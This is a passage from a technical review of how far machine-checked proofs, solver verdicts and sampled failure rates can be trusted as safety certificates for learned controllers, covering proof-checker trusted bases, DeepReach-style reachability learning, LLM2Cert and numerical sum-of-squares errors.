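A short stored proof can still take a long time to check. In Coq, a proof step can be a computation, and Ringer and colleagues point out that one such step can take as long as all the others combined.

Pollack also gives the example of NQTHM, a prover without a small checker. J Moore, who helped write it, once commented that for many years people who doubted its results would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer.

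### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, Necula applied the same idea to software from strangers. With proof-carrying code, the supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

Necula's checker relied on a set of rules about program types. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) write in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that a full-scale system has about a thousand such rules, many of them fairly complex. They add that existing soundness proofs were on paper and covered only prototype languages. One unsound rule would let an unsafe program through, even if the checker applied it correctly. Appel and colleagues therefore also require a proof of the rules from the axioms of logic and a description of the processor. The theorem to prove is that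 a program running on a Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range.

They then tried to make everything the recipient has to trust as small as possible. The result was 2,668 lines, not counting blank lines and comments.

| Part | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Type checking, which is how the program checks proofs | C | 167 |
| Data structures for proofs | C | 111 |
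| Parser | C | 428 |
| Main program, input and output, error messages | C | 97 |
| Logic and arithmetic | Specification | 295 |
| How the Sparc encodes its instructions | Specification | 460 |
| What each instruction does | Specification | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | Specification | 105 |

For comparison, Appel and colleagues give 50,000 to 200,000 lines of code for the trusted parts of various Java systems, and 36,000 for a Java system with proof-carrying code. They also avoided hidden code by writing the checker to use no library functions and make only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit.

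### What a line count leaves out

Only 278 of the 2,668 lines check proofs. More than half, 1,465 lines, describe the processor, and a mistake there can be as harmful as a bug in the checker.

Appel and colleagues call line count a crude measure of the trusted base, but better than nothing. Their own specification shows how crude it is. It originally had about 1,700 lines because it left out type information that the proof tool Twelf could fill in. Trusting that version would have meant trusting about 5,000 more lines of Twelf. When Twelf wrote out all the missing information, the specification grew to 11,000 lines, and they finally rewrote it by hand in 1,865. All three versions describe the same processor, but they make the trusted base look very different in size. Similarly, they used 55 lines of C for arithmetic in place of what would have been millions of lines of axioms.

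The programming language also affects a checker's size. Appel and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that this kind of program needs about half as many lines in ML as in C. Published checkers for the HOL logic range from a core of about 530 lines of ML, not counting the parser, to a complete program of 10,917 lines. The larger program is more efficient.

A small checker can still have bugs. Early Java-enabled browsers had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the minimal checker and its specification would contain 0.9 such bugs, and the 36,000-line system would contain 12. The rate is probably too high for code that people have read line by line, but it gives no reason to expect zero bugs.

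For a learned certificate, the difference in size between checker and specification may be even greater. A program that checks polynomial identities could be very short, while a model of a car with its tyres, sensors and road surfaces could run to thousands of lines. Readers can compare the processor description with a manual, but there is no manual for physical conditions such as wind.

### Small, proved correct, or one of several

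People can read all of a small checker, but they can overlook bugs, and bugs in the kernels of proof assistants were still being found in 2026. A simpler checker also needs larger proofs because, as Pollack explains, the more detail a proof leaves out, the more the checker has to reconstruct. Appel and colleagues accepted larger proofs to keep their checker simple. A sample proof of some basic lemmas about Sparc programs took up 4.2 million nodes in memory, even after they merged repeated parts. Their checker was still about four times faster than Twelf.

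A checker that is too long to read comfortably can still be proved correct. The best evidence that such proofs help comes from compilers. According to Ringer and colleagues, a program that generates tests found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of the compiler CompCert. But the correctness proof also needs a checker, and it must start from a specification. Appel and colleagues argue that for a checker as small as theirs, any machine-checked soundness proof would depend on a larger trusted base than the checker's own. They still consider such a proof useful as an additional reason to trust the checker.

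The code that runs may also differ from the code that was verified. Bryant and colleagues verify their checker in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and can translate it automatically into a language such as OCaml. Ringer and colleagues note that such translation can enlarge the trusted base. Bryant and colleagues also acknowledge that a bug in Rocq could undermine their correctness proof. For critical systems, they therefore want their checker to write out detailed proof steps that other programs can check.

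Running several independent checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. In a mailing-list discussion with Makarius (2016), Pollack gave as examples the stand-alone checker coqchk for Coq and the small prover HOL Zero for some versions of HOL. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only one in ten thousand. But programmers often make similar mistakes, and an attacker can search for a bad proof that both checkers accept.

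Independent checkers also don't protect against errors in anything they share. Appel and colleagues could check the same proof with both Twelf and their own checker, but about 70% of their trusted base was the specification, and they had no independent version of that. A second specification would have been hard to use, because proofs written for one are not valid for the other unless someone proves that the two match. Different provers also use different logics, so a proof usually has to be translated before another prover can check it, and the translation may contain errors.

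### Knowing which theorem the proof proves

Pollack divides the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions: whether the file contains a proof in the stated logic, and whether the theorem means what people think it means. A machine can answer the first but not the second, because the intended meaning exists only informally. A person therefore has to read the statement, the assumptions and every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The rest of the file, which may be far longer, can go unread.

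Suppose an engineer wants to define the unsafe set of the original disc example as all points with |x| ≥ 1.1 but types |x| ≤ −1.1. No point has a negative distance from the origin, so the unsafe set is empty. The constant function B = −1 then meets all three barrier conditions. It is at most zero on the starting set, and there are no unsafe states to check for condition 2 and no states with B = 0 to check for condition 3. Every correct checker would accept this certificate, so running more of them would not catch the error. The system would still be unsafe in the sense the engineer intended.

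A bad assumption can be just as damaging. Appel and colleagues show that adding one axiom that counts as a proof of any formula is enough to prove "false". So a supplier must not be able to add axioms or change the statement of the theorem.

Even careful readers depend on software to show them the theorem. They read text, but the kernel works on an internal data structure, so the programs that translate between the two are part of the trusted base. For example, a prover that displayed < and ≤ with the same symbol would hide the difference that condition 3 depends on. Wiedijk proposed testing for such faults by checking whether a system can read back every formula it prints. He called systems that fail this test Pollack-inconsistent, and according to Ringer and colleagues, he showed that all the proof assistants of the time failed it to some extent.

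Passing the test is not enough either. In an email exchange with Kubota, Mark Adams, the developer of HOL Zero, pointed out that a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". Every formula would come through the round trip unchanged, but people would misread the theorems. This is one reason to count the parser in a trusted base, as Appel and colleagues do. The parser makes up more than half of their C code.

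### Compilers and processors

People can read a proof checker's source code, but the computer runs the compiled program, which may differ from the source. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker changes the compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then remove both changes from the compiler's source code, because anyone who compiles the clean source with the infected compiler gets another infected compiler. The same attack could make a proof checker accept one particular false proof.

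How much this matters depends on whether someone might want the checker to accept a bad proof. Pollack considers it unlikely that an accidental compiler bug would cause this, and not credible that several independent platforms would make the same mistake. Appel and colleagues reply that in computer security, an adversary can study the checker and its compiler, find a bug, and design a false proof that exploits it. Engineers who verify their own controller are closer to Pollack's situation, while a regulator who receives proofs from companies with money at stake is closer to the one Appel and colleagues describe.

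There are two practical defences against an untrustworthy compiler. Pollack suggests compiling the checker with several compilers and comparing the results on the same proof. Appel and colleagues suggest reading the compiler's output. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, which a person could compare, though tediously, with the C code. They consider this infeasible for a Java system of 50,000 lines or more.

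Researchers have also verified whole stacks of software and hardware, from the programming language down to a model of the processor. But Pollack points out that the proof for such a stack is surely too long to read, so people need a trusted proof checker to believe it, and trust in the checker was the original problem. The proof also doesn't show that the physical chip behaves like the model, which has to be established by physics and testing.

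## The view that a measured failure rate is enough

Solvers and proof checkers need an argument that covers every state, and for many learned value functions nobody knows how to produce one. Exact checks can take hours even for a tiny network in six dimensions. Value functions for groups of cars or a quadrotor have nine to thirteen dimensions, about 1,500 neurons, and sine activations, which have no linear pieces to list. Some researchers conclude that they should measure the error of such a function instead. They run the controller from many random states, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be.

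### How DeepReach trains a value function

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network to approximate the reachability value function V(x, t), the closest approach to the unsafe set between t and T under the best possible steering. V can never exceed the present distance l(x), because the present counts as part of the period. And if the controller steers as well as possible, V stays constant along the trajectory until the moment of closest approach. One equation expresses both facts:

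min { ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, where H = max over controls u of ∇V · f(x, u).

H is the fastest rate at which any permitted control can raise V by moving the state. If there is a disturbance, H is the rate under the worst one. No time is left to move at the end of the period, so V(x, T) = l(x).

Training has three steps:

1. The network learns the end condition V(x, T) = l(x).
2. The program draws random states and times. The times start close to T and reach further back as training goes on, so that the known values at the end spread to earlier times.
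3. At each sampled point, the program computes the network's derivatives and the left-hand side of the equation. The loss penalises any difference from zero, as well as any error in the end condition.

Training doesn't require correct values of V for the earlier times. The end condition is needed because a constant lower than every value of l also satisfies the equation. Bansal and Tomlin chose sine activations because the loss depends on derivatives, and a ReLU network's derivatives are constant on each linear piece. The trained network also provides a controller, which picks the control that maximises ∇V · f at each state. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional collision problem and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage. Grid methods can handle up to about five dimensions.

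*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that the network approaches the true V everywhere if the loss goes to zero. In practice, training stops at a positive loss, so an engineer still doesn't know where the finished network is wrong.

### Raising the safe level

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct a finished network without retraining it. A state counts as safe only if its learned value at the start of the period is above a level δ, which they find as follows:

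1. Start with δ at minus infinity, so that every state counts as safe.
2. Draw N random states from the current safe set.
3. Simulate the learned controller from each of them until T. A run fails if it enters the unsafe set.
4. If any runs fail, raise δ to the highest learned value among their starting states and return to step 2 with new samples.
5. If no run fails, stop and accept the current safe set.

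If three runs fail, starting from states with learned values 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, the new level is 0.11. Every state at or below that level then counts as unsafe, although the controller may handle most of them well. In practice the loop ended within three or four rounds.

This works even if the learned values are inaccurate. A successful run shows that one controller avoids the unsafe set from that state, so the best possible controller can too. A poor network only raises δ and shrinks the safe set.

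The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the states in the accepted set are unsafe. The violation rate ε describes the system and its controller, while β is the risk that an unlucky sample made the guarantee false.

### How many runs without a failure

The required sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose that more than a share ε of the accepted set fails. A random state then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent states all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this risk at or below β, N must satisfy

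(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.000001, this gives 13.8155 / 0.0010005 ≈ 13,808.6, so 13,809 runs without a failure are enough.

For small ε, the required number of runs N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. Reducing β from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore only doubles N, but halving ε also doubles it. With β at one in a million, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take about 13.8 billion runs.

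The formula does not include the dimension of the system or the size of the network, so the same 13,809 runs are enough for a car with three state variables and a quadrotor with 13. Each run may take longer for the quadrotor.

The calculation applies to a single test of a set chosen beforehand. The loop above tests a new set in each round, and any round's test could pass by luck. If the loop may run for at most four rounds, using a quarter of β for each keeps the total risk below one in a million and raises N to 15,195. Lin and Bansal use a more conservative formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1). With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, it requires 75,683 runs per round, about twice the 36,823 that the simple formula gives.

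### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

A rule that allows no failures can discard a large region because of one bad state. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among N runs and choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

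They derive this bound from two fields. Scenario optimisation, which comes from control engineering, deals with problems that have infinitely many constraints, such as one for every possible state. The engineer solves the problem for a random sample of constraints, and the theory gives an upper bound on the share of the remaining constraints that the solution violates.

Conformal prediction, a machine-learning method, uses a model's errors on held-out examples to bound its error on the next one. It assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next example is then equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1. After k failures in N runs, a new state is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). For 13,809 runs without a failure, the risk for a new state is at most 1 in 13,810, or 0.007%. This is far below 0.1% because it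 is an average over all the samples someone might have drawn, both lucky and unlucky.

Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction both rank the sampled runs by how close they came to the unsafe set, then choose a cut-off. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, the common version that uses a held-out set, is a special case of scenario optimisation. Applying both methods to the same runs therefore gives no more evidence than applying one.

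In one of their tests, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of states are safe. Allowing failures can also enlarge the safe set. For three cars that must avoid each other, the safe set grew from 56% to 81% of the state space when the guaranteed level of safety fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, which allows 26 times as many failures.

### The early experiments

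The first three rows below show results from 2022, with 75,683 runs per round and no failures allowed. The other rows are from 2023, with some failures allowed.

| System | Dimensions | Allowed failure rate | Recovered safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that must avoid a circle | 3 | 0.1% | 0% smaller than the learned set |
| Car that must reach a circle | 3 | 0.1% | 10% smaller |
| Three cars that must avoid each other | 9 | 0.1% | 26% smaller |
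| Three cars that must avoid each other | 9 | 0.01% | 78.2% of the state space, 80% after retraining |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.01% | 33.4%, 36.6% after retraining |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0.01% | Nothing, 19% after retraining |

In 2022, Lin and Bansal also tested some of the accepted sets on a million new states each. The failure rate was 0.0032% for the car avoiding a circle and 0.0005% for the three cars, both far below the promised limit of 0.1%. The last column shows how much of each safe set was lost in meeting that limit. The nine-dimensional network lost a quarter of its safe set, and the network for the rocket with no-go zones lost all of its set until Lin and Bansal retrained it on the simulated outcomes. The retraining penalized overestimating a state's safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimating it.

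They also deliberately stopped training one network early, after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 passes. The network classified some unsafe states as safe, and the correction removed those states from the safe set. Most of the errors occurred near one heading, but the single level δ shrank the safe set at every heading. Dividing the states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered 35% more volume.

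### Ensembles and model-predictive guidance

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested whether several value functions work better than one. In their ten-dimensional simulation, a car overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches from the opposite direction. A simple controller drives the car and ignores the other vehicles. A learned safety controller takes over when the learned value of the next state, minus a conformal correction, is zero or less. They calculated the correction from 10,000 simulated states.

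They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In 50 trials, the simple controller alone crashed or left the road 46% of the time. With one network as a safeguard, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%. An ensemble that always followed the network with the highest corrected value failed 4% of the time, so it protected against a bad network but did not beat the best one. These rates are also very uncertain because there were only 50 trials. By the binomial formula above, two failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence.

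The network that failed in 22% of trials also had the largest correction. A large correction makes the safety controller take over early, in states that were rare in its training, so a larger correction can make the car less safe. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their guarantee. The calibration states came from runs with a different switching rule, so they may not be exchangeable with the states the deployed car encounters. They therefore add a second test, which counts failures in complete runs of the final controller.

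Other work from 2025 added estimates of V from model-predictive control to the network's training. This method simulates possible future control inputs and keeps the best, and the closest approach on that run gives the estimate. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepReach with MADR, a version that adds such estimates and also simulates hostile disturbances. On a three-dimensional problem with two aircraft, where a grid gives the correct answer, MADR matched the unsafe set slightly better overall. But a better overall fit can hide more of the dangerous errors, as MADR called 2.7% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 0.2% for DeepReach.

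### The disc under a statistical test

The disc example from the first section, where the system drifts slowly outward in 0.1% of directions, shows that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the length of the simulation. Even from the worst starting state, the system takes about 19,300 time units to become unsafe, so a billion runs of 1,000 time units each would still give a failure rate of zero.

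With a horizon of 20,000 time units, less than a millionth of the starting states in the disc fail, and 13,809 random samples would have about a 99% chance of missing them all. As the horizon grows further, the failing share approaches 0.1%. The claim that at most 0.1% of the states are unsafe is then true, even though the system has no barrier certificate.

The correction with δ would not help if the network had missed the wedge and its learned values depended only on the radius. With very long simulations, about 14 of the 13,809 runs would fail in the first round. Raising δ would shrink the disc, but the wedge takes up 0.1% of every smaller disc too, so about 14 runs would fail in the next round too.

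### What a measured rate trusts

Someone who accepts a measured failure rate trusts the sampler to draw independent states from the whole set and the simulator to solve the equations of motion accurately. They also trust the simulated motion to match that of the real machine. For example, *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) gives a guarantee for systems whose equations a network has learned from data, but it holds only if the real model error stays within the assumed bounds.

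Each simulated run tests the system against one particular disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an opponent, and a system that survives it might not survive the worst one. A proof that covers all disturbances avoids this problem. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work in both papers.

The states the machine encounters must also resemble the sampled ones. If the disc system always started at (1, 0), every run would eventually fail, and the 0.1% figure would be irrelevant. Even when the distributions match, a fleet that starts 10,000 times a day with a failure rate of 0.1% averages ten failures a day. Making β smaller does not solve either problem.

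Defenders of the statistical view have good answers to some of these objections. A proof also relies on a model of the machine, so testing in simulation adds no assumption by using one. The horizon can match the task. A drone with a 20-minute battery, for example, doesn't need a guarantee for a year. Engineers can also draw the starting states from those expected in use, as Tabbara and colleagues do in their second test. The simulation can run the same controller software as the machine, which would expose some errors that a proof about the network alone cannot. A customer who distrusts the manufacturer's test record can repeat the 13,809 simulations.

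These answers are convincing when failures happen by chance, but much weaker if an opponent can steer the machine into the failing 0.1%. The failure rate then depends on the opponent's skill rather than on the size of the failing set.

### Training the errors to be on the safe side

DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates of V equally, but only an overestimate can make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues therefore train their network, ConDR, towards a subsolution, which is a function W that is nowhere greater than V. It is enough that, at every state and time,

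W ≤ l(x) and ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0,

with H now computed from W. By the second inequality, some control always keeps W from falling. Along that run, W at the start is at most W at any later time, which in turn is at most l. If W is positive at the start, l stays positive and the run never enters the unsafe set. This is the barrier argument again, with the sign reversed and a control that the system can choose.

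ConDR guarantees the first inequality by construction. Whatever the network's weights are, the program calculates W by subtracting from l a positive amount that shrinks to zero at time T. For the second inequality, the loss penalises every sampled point where the left-hand side is below a small margin m. Another term rewards larger values of W. In a test without the extra terms that keep W high, the network classified every state as unsafe.

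Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this problem with a margin is never above V and is below it by at most m times the remaining time. With m = 0.02 and a period of one time unit, the gap is at most 0.02. Training only approximates the exact solution, so they also prove a result for real networks: if the second inequality fails by no more than e at any state and time, every state with W > eT at the start is safe. They estimate e from 200,000 samples, which gives a value that holds for 99% of points, not all of them, with 99.9% confidence. They acknowledge that this is not a formal certificate.

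| Measure | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states called safe, 3 dimensions | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Unsafe states called safe, 6 dimensions | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Sampled points that violate an inequality, 9 dimensions | 49% | 3% |
| Collisions, 9 dimensions (15.5% without a safeguard) | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Collisions, 13 dimensions (8.5% without a safeguard) | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR achieved this without calling far more states unsafe. When Givens and colleagues adjusted both methods to miss less than 1% of the unsafe states in three dimensions, ConDR's unsafe set covered 8.8% of the state space and DeepReach's covered 9.0%. In six dimensions, both sets covered 7.6%. However, when the opponent used a learned strategy in six dimensions, the aircraft with ConDR still collided in 7.8% of runs that began in states known to be safe.

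A bound that holds at every state in a region is possible in high dimensions if the region is small. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, consider the lack of deterministic guarantees a major drawback of learned value functions. They simulate one run and calculate how far any run from a nearby state could drift from it under any permitted disturbance. If the system would stay safe and reach its goal even with the largest drift, they certify the whole neighbourhood.

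In a twelve-dimensional drone race, the controller succeeded from 88.9% of random states in the learned safe set, but from every sampled state in the certified set. The check was fast enough to repeat ten times a second. It requires known limits on the disturbance and on how quickly nearby states can separate. The bound on their separation also grows with every step. If the distance can increase by 10% per step, it can quadruple in 15 steps. Each certified neighbourhood must therefore be small, so a large set needs many of them, and the number needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

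## How often accepted certificates fail a stricter check

A separate proof is more useful the more often solvers accept false claims. If they almost never do, a proof checker mostly adds work. Researchers have tested how often solvers make this mistake by rechecking certificates that other tools had accepted and by giving solvers problems with known answers.

### LLM2Cert

Cao and colleagues tested their system LLM2Cert, which uses both SMT solvers and the proof assistant Lean, on 105 problems. Of these, 54 require a proof of safety, and most of the rest concern stability. They built the benchmark by collecting 233 problems from earlier work, removing 153 that were duplicates, close variants, disguised simple systems or out of scope, and adding 25 harder ones. Some of the original papers had proved only a weakened condition, such as stability everywhere except in a small ball around the resting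 point, but the benchmark always requires the exact condition.

For each problem, LLM2Cert works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the system needs one, for the controller.
2. A program turns the proposal into a list of proof obligations and tests them on about 5,000 sampled states.
3. A router sends each remaining obligation to the SMT solvers or to Lean. Up to four solvers (Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal) run side by side for 30 seconds, and one unsat verdict is enough.
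4. If the solvers reach no verdict, the language model writes a Lean proof. It cannot change the statement it has to prove, and it has six attempts within 15 minutes.
5. If an obligation fails or stays open, the model receives the counterexample or the error messages and proposes another certificate. It can make up to five proposals in 40 minutes.

One of the safety problems shows why the solvers need help. The certificate is B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, and the solvers quickly confirmed three of its four obligations. The fourth, that Ḃ is negative on the unit circle, contains a cosine. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs bounded variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. On the circle,

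−Ḃ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂², where q = −7/5 + x₁²/5.

Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 in size and q at most 7/5, so the third term is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative, so −Ḃ is at least 1 − 7/10 = 3/10. Lean accepted the model's third attempt to write out this argument.

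LLM2Cert certified 81 of the 105 systems, including 45 of the 54 safety problems. It certified 57 using only the solvers and 60 using only Lean. Detailed error messages greatly helped the model repair its Lean proofs. Of 26 first proofs that had failed, it repaired one when given only the fact that the proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw messages, and 21 when a program had sorted the messages and looked up relevant lemmas. Most of the 24 unsolved systems ran out of time, so they may still have certificates.

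### What LLM2Cert trusts

The 81 certificates have 296 obligations, and 253 of them depend on a solver's unsat verdict. Lean proved the other 43, which belong to 29 certificates. For the remaining 52 certificates, Lean checked the theorem that the obligations imply safety or stability, but not the obligations themselves. LLM2Cert's trusted base therefore includes the Lean kernel, all four SMT solvers and the programs that translate obligations for each solver. It does not include the language model, which only makes proposals.

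Accepting the first unsat verdict makes the four solvers less reliable together than any one alone. If each solver wrongly returned unsat for one false obligation in 1,000, and their errors were independent, about four false obligations in 1,000 would be accepted. Requiring two solvers to agree would help, as it does with independent proof checkers, but often only one solver can handle an obligation, as with the cosine above.

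Cao and colleagues also ran each method alone on all 81 certificates, with 15 minutes per obligation. Lean fully proved 64, so a cautious user could drop the solvers from the trusted base for those. Lean was slower, averaging about 579 seconds per certificate, compared with 4 seconds for the solvers on the 59 they could confirm.

Both methods independently accepted 43 certificates. Lean cannot prove a false obligation, so a certificate that a solver wrongly accepted could not be among them, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the solvers than it seems. Any such certificate would be among the 17 that Lean could not finish. Nothing suggests that these 17 are false, but no kernel has fully confirmed them.

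### Rechecking other tools

Cao and colleagues ran five other tools on the problems each could handle, 51 in total. The tools certified 19 systems under their own conditions, and 11 of these certificates also held under the exact conditions. The recheck used the same kind of method as the original tool, so it tested the stricter conditions but did not produce kernel-checked proofs. One of the tools, SynNLF, learns polynomial Lyapunov functions and checks them by writing polynomials as sums of squares.

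| Tool | Type of check | Systems tried | Certified | Held under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for polynomial certificates | Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | SMT | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural certificates by Vertovec and colleagues | Linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | SMT | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | Numerical sums of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| All five, counting each system once | | 51 | 19 | 11 |

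None of the eight failures refutes a certificate. Four ended in δ-sat, which leaves the obligation undecided, and the other four were SynNLF certificates that failed a sum-of-squares check. Cao and colleagues treat both kinds of inconclusive result as open and report no state at which any of the eight certificates violates a condition.

A δ-sat result is hard to avoid for Lyapunov functions. For example, the system ẋ = −x has the Lyapunov function V(x) = x², whose rate of change, −2x², is negative everywhere except at the resting point x = 0, as required. But within about 0.022 of that point, the rate is less than 0.001 from zero, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 can't confirm that it is negative. Tools often exclude a small ball around the resting point for this reason, and a recheck that includes the ball can fail even if the function is valid.

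Under the exact conditions, 42% of the accepted certificates were unproved, but possibly none of them are false. With only 19 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fails the recheck would run from about 20% to 67% even if the systems were a random draw.

LLM2Cert certified 40 of the same 51 systems, including 23 that no other tool had certified. But its certificates are symbolic formulas, often as short as x₁² + x₂² − 1, and the argument above fits in a few lines. A neural network with hundreds of neurons has no such short description, so the comparison does not show that this approach would work for neural certificates.

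### Numerical sums of squares

SynNLF's failures point to a known weakness of sum-of-squares proofs. To show that a polynomial p is never negative, a program picks a list z of simple terms, such as 1, x and x², and looks for a symmetric matrix G with p = zᵀGz. If G has no negative eigenvalues, zᵀGz is a sum of squares. Most solvers for this problem use floating-point numbers, so p and zᵀGz match only approximately and an eigenvalue of G may be slightly negative. The solver has then found a sum of squares for a slightly different polynomial.

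Rounding can often repair this. For p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1 and the terms 1, x and x², the matrix must have the form

| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | a |
| **x** | 0 | −1 − 2a | 0 |
| **x²** | a | 0 | 1 |

and it has no negative eigenvalues as long as a is between −1 and −1/2. Suppose a solver returns a = −0.7320508 and 0.4641017 for the middle entry. The middle entry should be 0.4641016, so the numbers do not quite describe p. Rounding a to −3/4 and recalculating the middle entry as 1/2 gives

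x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 3/4)² + x²/2 + 7/16,

which anyone can check by hand.

This worked because a could take a range of values. For x⁴ − 4x² + 4, which equals (x² − 2)², only a = −2 will do. If the solver returns −1.9999998, rounding to three decimal places happens to give −2, but keeping all seven leaves a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) describes the general rule that rounding and then correcting the entries works if the numerical error is small enough compared with how far the eigenvalues are above zero.

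Rounding cannot help when the claim is false. For the original disc, the exact identity leaves a small negative constant, which a solver with a loose tolerance could treat as zero.

It is also possible for the claim to be true and the proof false. Lasserre and Magron (2018), in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*, discuss the polynomial

f(x, y) = x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1/27.

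The polynomial f is never negative, because x², y² and 1 − x² − y² add up to 1, and three positive numbers with that sum have a product of at most 1/27. But f is not a sum of squares, and adding a constant, however large, does not make it one. Yet a standard double-precision solver reported that f plus about 0.0001 was a sum of squares. The solver had in effect added tiny multiples of high powers such as x¹⁶, which do make a sum of squares possible. It also located the four lowest points of f correctly to four digits. Rounding cannot turn this output into an exact sum of squares for f plus a constant, because no such sum exists.

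Lasserre and Magron conclude that results from such solvers cannot be trusted as they stand. Stricter tolerances or high-precision arithmetic remove the paradox but take longer, and exact methods can handle only moderately sized problems.

A remedy that takes less computation is to require a margin in advance, so that the solver must keep every eigenvalue above a small positive number. A rigorous test can then show that an exact solution exists nearby. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan developed this kind of padding in *Validating Numerical Semidefinite Programming Solvers for Polynomial Invariants* (2016), after finding that solvers were often unreliable for proving properties of programs and control systems.

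Another remedy is to bound the effect of the mismatch. A polynomial of degree 6 in two variables has 28 coefficients. If each is off by at most 10⁻⁸ and neither variable exceeds 1 in absolute value, the total error is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so a barrier condition with a margin of 10⁻⁶ still holds. With ten variables there are 8,008 coefficients and the error could reach 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the same margin would be far too small. Henrion and colleagues go further and convert the numerical solution into an exact one with rational numbers. They round it, compensate for each mismatch with a constant, and then adjust the solution to account for these constants, which slightly weakens the final bound.

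### Networks with hidden counterexamples

It is hard to tell when a neural-network verifier is wrong. If a verifier reports that a property holds and nobody can find a counterexample, the verdict may be right, or the counterexample may just be hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem by training networks with deliberately planted counterexamples.

The property is that a small change to an input never changes the network's classification. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify, by only a small margin, one chosen input close to each of ten examples, and to classify correctly all the other nearby inputs that a standard attack found. They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 counterexamples, across 26 networks, that these attacks missed. On two networks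 they measured, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

The table shows how often each verifier wrongly reported that the property held. Two of the verifiers can divide a problem either by neurons or by inputs.

| Verifier | False "verified" verdicts | Planted counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by neurons | 10 | 206 |
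| α,β-CROWN, dividing by inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the errors by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in a library that both tools use. The bug affected average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. The library computed wrong bounds, without warning, when neighbouring patches overlapped or had gaps between them. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between these two verifiers would not have protected against the bug, because both used the faulty code. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from how it interacts with an external optimiser, but the cause is still unknown.

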